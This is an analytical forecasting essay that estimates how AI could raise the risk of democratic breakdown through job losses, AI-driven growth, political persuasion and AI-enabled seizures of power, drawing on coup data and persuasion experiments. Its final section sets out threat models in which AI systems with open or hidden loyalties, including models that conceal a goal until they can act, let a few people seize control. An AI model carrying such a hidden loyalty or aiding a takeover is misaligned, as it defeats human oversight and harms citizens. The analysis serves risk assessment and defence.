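AI could affect elections long before elites stop needing workers. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig linked exposure to industrial robots with more support for the radical right in western Europe, and Frey, Berger and Chen linked it with more support for Donald Trump in the 2016 American election. Citizens in these cases still had their leverage, and some used their votes to protest against the effects of automation on them.

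A radical party that gains votes will end democracy only if it wins power, wants to dismantle democracy, and succeeds. Suppose job losses raise the chance that such a party wins from 20 to 25 percent, and a party that wins has a 20 percent chance of ending democracy. The extra risk is 0.05 × 0.20, or one percentage point. For a democracy that started with a 4 percent risk over 15 years, that is a multiplier of about 1.25. The chances of winning and of ending democracy are both guesses here, and a forecaster could replace them with estimates based on polling and on what similar parties did in office.

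Democracies have survived some unemployment crises but not others. Dorrell notes that German unemployment was just over 30 percent in 1933, the year Hitler took power. In the early 2010s, trust in political institutions fell in Greece, Portugal and Spain as unemployment rose, but all three remained democracies. Workers can also slow automation while employers still need them. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after striking in 2023, and American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment.

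It is unclear whether AI will produce the same political reaction as robots did. Robots mainly replaced factory workers, often in towns that depended on one industry, while AI can also replace office workers, who live in different places and vote differently. These office workers might turn to parties that promise redistribution and do not attack the courts or the press.

### The growth trap

Democracies with higher incomes have broken down less often, as Przeworski, Limongi and Treisman all found, so a model based on past cases will predict that AI-driven growth protects democracies. Some forecasters expect AI to raise growth to 20 or 30 percent a year. After ten years of 25 percent growth, an economy would be more than seven times as large as after ten years of 2.5 percent growth. In Treisman's Polity model, the extra income would multiply the annual risk of breakdown by about 0.31, and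 the faster growth would multiply it by about 0.15. Together they would cut the risk by 95 percent, from 0.3 percent a year to about 0.015 percent.

The model's prediction would be the same if a few shareholders received all the extra income and most citizens lost their jobs. Treisman's sample contained no economy that grew that fast while it stopped needing workers, so his data could not correct this error.

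Whether the prediction is right depends on why income protects democracy. Przeworski and Limongi suggested that people with plenty have less to gain from a dictatorship. If that is the reason, growth would still help as long as citizens received a share of it, even without jobs. But if income protects democracy because rich economies have depended on skilled workers and spread ownership widely, growth that removes those conditions could make democracy less safe.

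Oil is the best evidence that the source of income matters, since several countries became rich from it without becoming democratic. But that evidence comes mainly from autocracies, and on average oil has not made existing democracies less safe. Von Knebel also cites Boese and colleagues, who found that economic development made democratic decline less likely to begin but gave no protection once it had begun. A forecaster should therefore expect even less protection from AI-driven growth in a country whose democracy is already declining, such as the United States.

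A simple way to avoid the trap is to replace GDP per person with the median household's income after taxes and benefits. If the economy grows sevenfold and that income doubles, only the doubling should count, which multiplies the risk by about 0.67. Even this may lower the risk too much if the household's income now comes from a government that can stop paying it.

### Whether votes and ownership can replace leverage

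Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, but democratic governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. Goldstein and Salib give a general explanation based on selectorate theory, a model in which leaders spend money on whoever keeps them in office. An autocrat can buy the loyalty of a few generals and officials, while a democratic leader has to satisfy about half the voters, whether or not they work. Goldstein and Salib expect a majority without jobs to vote for redistribution, and think that even a single private company that owned all AI labour would be politically easy to expropriate.

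This is a good reason to doubt that citizens without jobs would be powerless in a working democracy. But it assumes that elections still decide who governs, and a leader who wanted to end democracy would change that. Pensioners have never had to defend elections alone, because workers, soldiers and officials also had an interest in defending them. The reply that institutions persist has the same weakness. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich find it hard to take back the vote partly because doing so requires a coup, and a coup is easier when few people need to cooperate.

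Goldstein and Salib answer that technology may also strengthen citizens against the state by making powerful weapons cheaper. They add that AI systems with their own goals might make demands on leaders, as workers do now. Cheap weapons would be an unattractive safeguard because terrorists could use them too, and nobody knows whether AI systems would side with citizens.

Redistribution could prevent poverty without restoring leverage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if citizens live on state payments financed by AI, the government gains power over them as they lose power over it. Growiec and colleagues find that the policies most likely to reduce inequality include a basic income financed by taxes on capital and a scheme that gives everyone a share of capital. Broad private ownership is the better replacement for the leverage that comes from work, because a government can stop a monthly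 payment with one decision, while taking shares from millions of owners would need many more people to cooperate and would probably meet more resistance.

Either policy would have to pass while voters still had enough power to demand it, and the cost could be high. In International Monetary Fund research on Britain that Dorrell cites, a 15 percent tax on capital income cost households more than twice as much as it raised. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI use at the point of sale instead, partly because AI companies can shift their profits to countries with low taxes. They want governments to act while those governments still have an incentive to do so.

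### A range for the multiplier

The starting values suggest an upper limit of about 7 for L, because the risk is 0.3 percent a year for a rich, long-established democracy and 2 percent for an average one. L would be that high only if AI removed everything that made rich democracies safer. It should be lower, because AI would not erase a country's long experience of democracy, and some of the gap may have nothing to do with leverage. If AI removed a third of the protection, measured in ratios, L would be the cube root of 7, or about 1.9.

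At the low end, the average effect of oil on existing democracies suggests a value of 1. The value could be even lower if growth raised most people's incomes.

| AI progress | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Rapid, once AI has spread through the economy | 0.8 | 2 | 5 |

These values are judgments. They already include the effects of growth and of job losses on voting, so adjusting the base rate for those again would count them twice. The central value for slow progress is slightly above 1 because job losses could increase support for leaders who want to remove limits on their power, even while most people keep their economic leverage. The range for rapid progress is wide because the theory and the oil evidence support very different values.

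For a question about 2027 to 2041, a forecaster might set L to 1 before 2032 and use the values for rapid progress from 2032 on. A democracy with a starting risk of 0.3 percent a year would then have about a 7 percent chance of breaking down with the central value and about 15 percent with the high value, compared with about 4 percent if L stayed at 1 throughout. At the 1.1 percent starting risk suggested for the United States, the central value would raise the chance from about 15 to 24 percent.

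The labour share of income and the share of government revenue from taxes on work would show whether citizens were losing leverage. Average wages would be a poor warning sign. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from Korinek and Suh, wages rise as AI automates more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. If the labour share fell sharply in several democracies and they held up as well as the rest, L should move towards 1. If those democracies began to decline more often, even where households received generous benefits, L should move towards the high end of its range.

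Researchers could narrow the range sooner with historical data. They could add the labour share and median household income to models such as Treisman's and see whether GDP still predicts survival. They could also compare oil-producing democracies where most people depended on public jobs and subsidies with those where most worked outside the state and paid tax. If the first group broke down much more often, the average of zero would hide a real danger, and the central value of 2 would probably be too low.

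## How to set the risk from changes in information and persuasion

The information multiplier, I, represents how the annual risk of breakdown changes when AI alters what citizens see and hear about politics. For AI to end a democracy this way, what people see and hear has to change what they believe or whom they trust, and this has to change how they vote. Their votes then have to put or keep in power a leader who wants to dismantle democracy, and that leader has to succeed.

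Most studies stop after the first or second step. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot and survey them afterwards, but they can't do the same with countries and their leaders. A forecaster therefore has precise figures for how much a conversation changes opinions, but very little evidence on whether changed opinions make a democratic breakdown more likely.

### Mobile internet and social media

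Some of the best evidence that an information technology changed votes concerns 3G, the first mobile networks that let people browse freely and stream video on a phone. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, matched surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with the spread of 3G from 2008 to 2017. They compared regions of the same country that got 3G at different times. They also used the frequency of lightning, which slows network construction but has little to do with politics, in case regions already turning against the government had got 3G first. Both methods indicated that 3G lowered confidence in the national government. Over the decade, 39 percent of people in an average region gained access, which lowered confidence by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent.

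The effect on votes was larger. Using 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies, Guriev and colleagues estimated that the spread of 3G over the decade reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing.

The effects of 3G were not all bad for democracy. Confidence in government fell only where the internet was uncensored and the government was at least somewhat corrupt, and it rose in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark. It fell partly because voters learned about real corruption. Populists already in government also lost votes, so 3G could help a would-be autocrat win office and then make it harder for them to stay in power.

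*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles on digital media and politics. Harmful associations, such as lower trust and more populism and polarization, were more pronounced in established democracies, while beneficial ones, such as more political participation, often appeared in autocracies and newer democracies. This is a reason to expect I to be above 1 for a country like the United States, but not a strong one, because only 24 of the articles reported causal evidence and the review counts any loss of trust in institutions as harmful, even when the institutions deserved it.

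Experiments during the 2020 American election found much smaller effects. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) randomly chose some of about 35,000 users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the vote. The effects on polarization, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were all close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but that result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months. The new feed changed what they saw but had no measurable effect on their polarization or political knowledge.

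The 3G study and the platform experiments can both be right. Someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among people who use it and votes for politicians who campaign on it, whereas 3G reached whole regions and stayed. A 15-year forecast needs the lasting, society-wide effect, so the small effects found in 2020 are less reassuring than they look. Base rates that use breakdowns since 2000 already include part of whatever effect smartphones and social media had, so the multiplier should cover only what AI adds.

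### How far an AI conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI model instructed to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's agreement with a policy by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The estimated effect was 15.9 points with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

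The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the most persuasive setups, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

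Votes move less than opinions on policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for candidates in real elections. The experiments had more than 2,300 participants in the United States, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, and about 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American.

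| Candidate the AI supported | Rise in the share who said they would vote for that candidate |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris (United States) | 2.1 points |
| Donald Trump (United States) | 1.4 points |
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 5.0 points |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada), AI free to use facts | 7.2 points |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada), AI told to avoid facts | 2.5 points |

The effects were also larger in Poland than in the United States, perhaps because American voters already knew the candidates well and had firmer views of them. If so, persuasion would work best when the candidates are newcomers. In the American follow-up survey, participants who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were still 3 points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who had talked to the pro-Trump AI, but support for Trump no longer differed between the two groups.

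AI now also persuades people better than human experts do, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. Even after coaching from the AI that had beaten them, they trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

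That result suggests that AI's advantage comes more from the amount of information it can deliver than from insight into the person it is talking to. Participants were also bad at noticing false information. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that relied on one conversation in spring would therefore retain little of the effect by November.

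A larger problem for campaigns is getting voters to talk to the AI at all. The researchers paid participants, who talked for a median of 14 minutes in the 2026 experiments. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Without payment, most voters would close the chat window. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues accept that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

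### AI in the elections of 2024 to 2026

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) describes how experts had warned that 2024 would be the first "AI election", with a flood of deepfakes and invented evidence of fraud. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 US election cycle. By late October 2026, ahead of the midterms on 3 November, it had counted 220 such ads worth more than $137 million. It considers this an undercount because AI is hard to detect, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026).

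The law firm Jones Walker reports in *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026) that the ads ran in 34 states and only 27 percent carried a disclaimer. Republican candidates and groups sponsored 81 percent of the ads. Some researchers consider most of this material caricature, which is less dangerous than a convincing fake but can still mislead. One ad in North Carolina showed an AI-generated version of a state Senate candidate, who owns a yoga studio, in physically impossible poses. Although the ad was labelled as AI, her supporters asked her why she had agreed to the filming.

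Foreign governments also used AI. OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to write almost 100 false news stories under the names of seven invented reporters (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Legitimate outlets had published some of the stories.

These figures measure how much campaigns and governments used AI, not how many votes it changed. The spending figure includes the full amount spent on ads in which AI may have made only a few seconds. A static ad should also be less persuasive than a conversation, since in the 2025 British experiments, talking with an AI was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a message it had written.

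An information campaign can harm a democracy even if nobody proves that it changed an election result. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court cancelled the presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had won the first round. It is unclear how much AI contributed. Cancelling the vote itself harmed Romanian democracy, and EIU lowered the country's score for 2024 to 5.99, just inside the hybrid category. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts also worry that voters will begin to doubt what is real. A losing candidate could use that doubt to reject a fair result.

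Ordinary chatbot use may come to matter more than ads. The Standard cites a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details from an AI search summary. Both parties now have groups that study how to change what chatbots say about candidates. Only 1 percent of respondents called AI their most credible source, but people may read only an AI summary even if they don't trust it much.

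### Whether voters punish undemocratic candidates

A leader who wants to dismantle democracy usually needs votes from people who say they support democracy. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested whether Americans would act on that support. They showed respondents pairs of imaginary candidates with different parties and policies, some of whom took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings made by judges from the other party. Candidates who took such a position lost about 11.7 percent of their vote share. In the pairings most like real elections, where candidates' policies match their parties, they lost only 3.5 percent, because few voters would switch to a party they disagreed with.

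Later work broadly supports a small penalty. Svolik, Avramovska and colleagues ran similar experiments in seven European countries for *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (2023) and found that far-right supporters were among the most tolerant of undemocratic behaviour. Malzahn and Hall's *Election-Denying Republican Candidates Underperformed in the 2022 Midterms* estimates from real election results that statewide Republican candidates who denied the 2020 result did two to three points worse than other Republicans.

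A penalty of that size can decide a close race but won't change the result of a safe one. Voters also have to recognise that an act is undemocratic before they will punish it. Krishnarajan (2023), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, found that people tended to see such acts as democratic when they agreed with the politician's policies. AI might therefore do more damage by supplying plausible justifications for firing a judge than by inventing a scandal about an opponent. The large persuasion experiments did not test such justifications separately, so they can't show how well they would work.

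### How AI could protect democracy

The same ability to supply facts at length can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had an AI model argue against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and it had not rebounded two months later. The effect was more durable than the political persuasion in the 2025 and 2026 experiments, perhaps because nobody was arguing the other side in the meantime.

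*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 paper, reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. If each party's supporters come to think the main chatbots favor the other side, these corrections would fail with the people who need them most.

AI may also help people with opposing views to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a model to read the opinions of a small group and write a statement that all its members might accept. The members criticised the draft and the model revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, a modest margin, and groups were less divided afterwards.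 For a large country, it matters more that a model can do this for thousands of groups at once, which human mediators can't.

Both studies recruited volunteers, so whether ordinary voters would take part is as uncertain here as it is for persuasion by campaigns. But some protective uses need no recruitment, because people already ask chatbots about elections. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. However, most of the chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

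### From one conversation to a breakdown

A worked example shows how little of the chain rests on data. Suppose that a candidate who wants to dismantle democracy is tied with an opponent, and that only this candidate uses AI to talk to voters. The gain in vote share is:

gain = share of voters reached × effect per conversation × share of the effect left on election day

If the campaign reaches 10 percent of voters, each conversation has the 2-point effect found in the American experiment, and half the effect lasts, the candidate gains 0.1 × 2 × 0.5, or 0.1 points. The effect of this gain on the chance of winning depends on how uncertain the result was beforehand. In an even race where the forecast of the candidate's vote share has a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of winning rises from 50 percent to Φ(0.1 / 2), or 52 percent, where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to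 the left of the value in parentheses.

The remaining steps are guesses. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a tied election of this kind happens within 15 years, and a 20 percent chance that such a candidate ends democracy after winning. The extra risk is then 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.16 percentage points, on top of the starting risk of about 4.4 percent for a rich, long-established democracy.

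| Assumptions | Rise in the chance of winning | Multiplier if 2% of such winners end democracy | Multiplier if 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% reached, 2-point effect, 15% of it lasts | 0.06 points | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% reached, 2-point effect, 50% lasts | 2 points | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 30% reached, 7-point effect, all of it lasts | 35 points | 1.07 | 1.7 |

The probability of the last step can't be much above 20 percent without contradicting the base rate. A 40 percent chance of such an election, a 50 percent chance of winning it and a 20 percent chance of ending democracy multiply to 4 percent, which is nearly all of the starting risk. Below that limit the data give little guidance, and raising the probability from 2 to 20 percent changes the multiplier in the bottom row more than any result from the persuasion experiments could.

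The example leaves out the opponent, who can buy the same AI. If both sides use it equally well, the gains roughly cancel. They would not cancel if the advantage belonged to whoever controls the AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that developers could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access. Suppose half of voters regularly use an assistant that slants its answers toward one candidate, and this shifts their vote by 2 points. The effect doesn't fade because they keep using the assistant. That candidate gains 1 point overall and wins a tied race 69 percent of the time. With the 20 percent assumption, the multiplier is about 1.4.

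By the same calculation, if accurate answers from widely used assistants move the vote one point against the undemocratic candidate, that candidate wins only 31 percent of the time and the multiplier falls to about 0.65. A one-point shift in either direction, caused by what a few companies' products tell voters, could therefore determine whether I is above or below 1.

### Values for the information multiplier

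| AI progress | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| Rapid, once most voters rely on AI for information | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2 |

These values are judgments. The central values are above 1 because earlier digital media did more harm in established democracies than elsewhere, and because 3G helped populists more than other opposition parties. They stay close to 1 because the effects of persuasion fade, campaigns struggle to reach people, and opponents can respond. The high value for rapid progress is slightly above the 1.7 in the example, to allow for several close elections in 15 years and for damage that doesn't come through votes, such as losers rejecting a fair result.

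The range is wider under rapid progress mainly because more people would depend on AI, and only partly because AI would be more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers estimated that a model trained with a hundred times more computing power would be only about 3 points more persuasive, although better training for persuasion could add more.

For a democracy with a starting risk of 0.3 percent a year, keeping I at 1.2 for the whole period raises the 15-year risk from 4.4 to 5.3 percent. The low and high values of I for rapid progress give 3.1 and 8.6 percent. The leverage multiplier already includes votes that change because of job losses, so they don't belong in I.

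## How to set the risk that someone uses AI to seize power

The seizure probability, q, is the chance that a person or small group uses AI to take control of a democracy during the forecast period. No one has yet seized a country this way, so the forecaster has to start with ordinary coups and ask which obstacles to them AI might remove.

### How often people try

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) presents a widely used dataset that Powell and Thyne still update. They count a coup attempt when soldiers or other members of the state elite illegally and openly try to unseat the head of the executive, and they count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Cline Center's larger *Coup d'État Project* dataset lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed ones between 1945 and early 2026, so slightly more than half succeeded.

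Powell and Thyne's definition leaves out self-coups, because the leader is already in office. John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, of which more than four in five succeeded. About 15 of the attempts, a third of the total, took place in the past decade. Over roughly 900 democracy-years, that is a rate of 1.7 percent a year for each democracy.

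Both kinds of coup are rare in rich democracies. Bermeo's *Supplemental List of Coded Coups* (2016) lists coups in countries that scored at least +6 on Polity. None of its twelve cases from 1958 to 1970 was in a rich country. They include Burma, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Korea, which was then poor. The only collapse in Przeworski's later count of rich democracies was Thailand's coup of 2014. Chin and Wright include two recent self-coup attempts in rich democracies, both of which failed: Donald Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 American election and South Korea's martial law of 2024.

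Self-coups usually succeed partly because leaders choose when to try, so the success rate doesn't mean that four in five elected leaders could end democracy if they wanted to.

### Why a coup needs cooperation

A coup leader needs active help from some people and inaction from many more. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. A minority of an army can therefore be enough to carry out a coup. But the new rulers also have to run the country, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it.

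South Korea shows how much can depend on individuals. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, when the opposition controlled the National Assembly. According to GIGA (2025), a German research institute, he had prepared by appointing former students of his old high school to key posts in the military, police and intelligence services, and commanders had met secretly during the year. Elite troops secured the election commission's buildings, while soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly.

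The plan failed at parliament. The troops arrived late, some soldiers refused orders or deliberately stalled, and citizens blocked other soldiers from entering the main hall. That gave 190 of the 300 legislators time to get inside. Just after 1 a.m., all 190, including 18 members of Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. Yoon announced its end at about 4:30 a.m., according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*.

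Senior officials did less to stop him. Several participants testified that Yoon had simply informed his ministers of the decision (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The Constitutional Court ruled that the national police chief carried out orders he clearly knew were unlawful, according to Newsday. Many soldiers obeyed too. GIGA's analysts think a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded.

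The courts acted after the danger had passed. The Constitutional Court voted 8–0 to remove Yoon in April 2025 (Won 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). A criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026, and he appealed. Court orders also need people to enforce them, and Yoon's security service blocked investigators when they first tried to arrest him.

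### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires. If machines had blockaded the National Assembly and followed only Yoon's orders, no soldier could have stalled and the crowd might not have got through. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategic planning and weapons development, so it applies mainly to the rapid scenario. Three conditions would raise the risk.

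In the first, AI systems that replace soldiers and officials openly obey whoever holds office. "Loyal" here means only that developers have trained a system to follow one person's instructions. Such loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. A president is often the formal head of the armed forces, and could reasonably ask for military systems that follow presidential orders. Developers might train the systems to obey both the president and the law without specifying which comes first when the two conflict. Governments might also rush the systems into service during a war or other emergency, before anyone had settled which comes first.

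The second condition is that an AI system has hidden loyalties. It might appear to serve a government while secretly favouring someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought's team considers today's hidden loyalties basic and easy to discover. The team worries about a later stage, when AI does most of the work of building new AI and few employees are left to notice tampering.

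The third condition is exclusive access, where a few people control AI much stronger than anyone else's. High costs could reduce the number of developers, and a government could merge them into one national project. Company executives could also keep the strongest models to themselves. Unlike the other two, this condition doesn't require governments or armies to have adopted AI widely, so it could arise sooner.

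The conditions also reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could more easily hide a loyalty from auditors, whose tools would be weaker. A forecaster who treated the three as independent would underestimate how often they occur together.

### What stands in the way

Rival developers are probably the best protection against a company seizing power. Davidson thinks even two developers would provide much of the benefit, because each could check the other's systems and an army could use both. Rival developers offer less protection against a president, who could demand loyal systems from all of them.

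Military security also works mainly against companies. An automated army would contain hundreds of different AI systems, and Davidson doubts that anyone could easily make them all obey one hidden controller. Contractors would review the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign sabotage. A company that installed a hidden loyalty would also risk someone discovering it years later with a better test. A president who openly asked for obedient systems would face none of these technical problems, but legislators and judges could object while there was still time.

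An executive might also fear the AI itself. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that a system able to hide its loyalty to a company might also be hiding goals of its own. Davidson replied that a company could have good evidence its system was safe, but he agreed that the fear would make some executives hesitate. It would be least likely to deter those who are most confident in their own safety tests.

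Armies often keep equipment for decades, and slow adoption of AI gives democracies more time. But a seizure wouldn't require a fully automated army, just as past coups have not required every battalion. Slow adoption therefore reduces the risk from openly or secretly loyal systems more than the risk from exclusive access.

### Working through a 10 percent estimate

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10 percent but called the number "very made up". He thought it likely that a few companies would control very powerful AI and that their leaders would want more influence. He was less sure that someone would take an extreme step, such as giving an AI a hidden loyalty, before society introduced checks, or that the attempt would work. If each of these two steps has a 40 percent chance, the combined chance is 16 percent, which he considered roughly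 in line with his answer.

He then wondered whether to combine the company and government routes. If each has a 16 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one seizure is 1 − 0.84², or about 29 percent. They probably aren't independent, because both require very powerful AI to be controlled by a few people. Suppose that condition has a 40 percent chance, and that each route then independently has a 40 percent chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one seizure is then 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²), or about 26 percent.

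Linking the steps within one route has a larger effect. People are more likely to attempt a coup when they expect it to work. If attempts succeeded 80 percent of the time, as self-coups by elected leaders have, the chance of a seizure of power by a single route would be 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent. That is probably too high for the United States, since the two recent attempts in rich democracies failed.

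Davidson also gave no period for his 10 percent. If it covers the period up to 2100 and the annual risk is constant, only about 2 percentage points of it fall between 2027 and 2041. A constant risk is unlikely, though, because the danger should be greatest when AI is improving quickly and governments have not yet adapted. In a later interview, *Tom Davidson* by Selcuk Gultasli, he gave a roughly 50 percent chance that AI would begin improving itself in a rapid feedback loop within five years. That suggests much of his 10 percent falls before 2041.

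The last adjustment is needed because the formula uses the probability under rapid progress, while Davidson's figure is an overall probability. If the entire 10 percent risk fell before 2041 and only in the rapid scenario, which has a weight of 45 percent here, q would be 10 / 0.45, or about 22 percent.

| Reading of Davidson's estimate | Probability |
|---|---|
| Two independent steps, one route | 16% |
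| One route, with attempts succeeding 80% of the time | 32% |
| Two independent routes | 29% |
| Two routes that share a condition | 26% |
| 10% spread evenly to 2100, share before 2041 | 2% |
| 10% before 2041, all under rapid progress | 22% |

Reasonable readings of one rough guess therefore range from 2 to 32 percent. The estimate helps identify which assumptions matter, but it can't determine q.

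### Power without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated even if nobody stages a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, she described a scenario in which America still holds elections. Parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to choose candidates, and voters without jobs support whoever promises the best benefits. A small group decides foreign policy and investment, and most people accept this because they are getting richer.

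Qureshi objected that people would be outraged to lose political rights they had fought for. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote, but thought it could stop mattering. She also accepted that AI might help many people coordinate against an elite. Her prediction is hard to test, because the early signs would look much like ordinary lobbying and media bias.

This outcome belongs in the separate question about whether elected officials can still overrule an AI system or its owner, rather than in q, because V-Dem could still class such a country as an electoral democracy.

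### Which current facts should change the estimate

The number of leading developers matters most for the company route. In April 2025, Forethought noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. If only one company remained at the frontier, q should rise considerably. A fourth or fifth strong competitor would lower q by less, because two or three independent developers can already check one another.

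The size of the lead matters as well as the number of competitors. In late 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. At that pace, a three-month lead could give a company an advantage that previously took almost six months to build. Rivals may be speeding up too, which would cancel part of the effect.

Davidson told Gultasli that Anthropic had reportedly withheld its Claude Mythos model from wide release because it was exceptionally good at hacking. Such a restriction keeps a dangerous tool away from criminals, but it also means that perhaps only a few hundred or a few thousand people can use a powerful system. Giving legislators, courts and independent auditors access would reduce that imbalance without releasing the model to everyone.

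For the government route, the forecaster should look at the rules for military and official use of AI. Davidson told Filan that existing American law might allow the armed forces to program robots to follow the president's orders. Human officials have more room to refuse. In April 2026, for example, a South Korean appeals court held that officials need not follow unlawful instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. A binding law that required military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and divided control of it among several people, would justify a lower q. A voluntary promise would justify a much smaller reduction, because the leader it was meant to restrain might be able to abandon it.

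Some safeguards move the risk from one group to another. Hadshar points out that government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but may give officials more control over the company's AI. A forecaster who lowers the probability that a company seizes power because of a new oversight law should check whether to raise the probability that government officials do.

### A range for the seizure probability

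Forecasters can estimate a range for this risk in the United States under rapid AI progress by splitting it into three steps. First, before 2041, someone has enough control over powerful AI to attempt a takeover without the cooperation this usually requires. Second, someone tries, and third, the attempt ends democracy.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conditions exist | 25% | 50% | 70% |
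| Someone tries, if they exist | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| The attempt succeeds | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Seizure probability over 15 years | 1% | 5% | 20% |

These are judgments, but past coups can provide some guidance for the last two steps. At 1.7 percent a year, the average democracy has about a 23 percent chance of a self-coup attempt in 15 years. Rich democracies have fewer attempts, but more people might try if they no longer needed an army's support, so 20 percent is a reasonable central value. The 50 percent chance of success is close to the success rate of ordinary coups. Machines that obey the plotters could raise that chance, though untested systems and rival developers could lower it.

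The central value is below most readings of Davidson's estimate because the first step requires several things to go wrong at once, and governments have some time to prevent them. A forecaster might halve this value for a democracy with no leading AI company and little military automation. In the slower scenario, q can be about 1 percent, since AI that can replace soldiers and officials could still arrive in the late 2030s.

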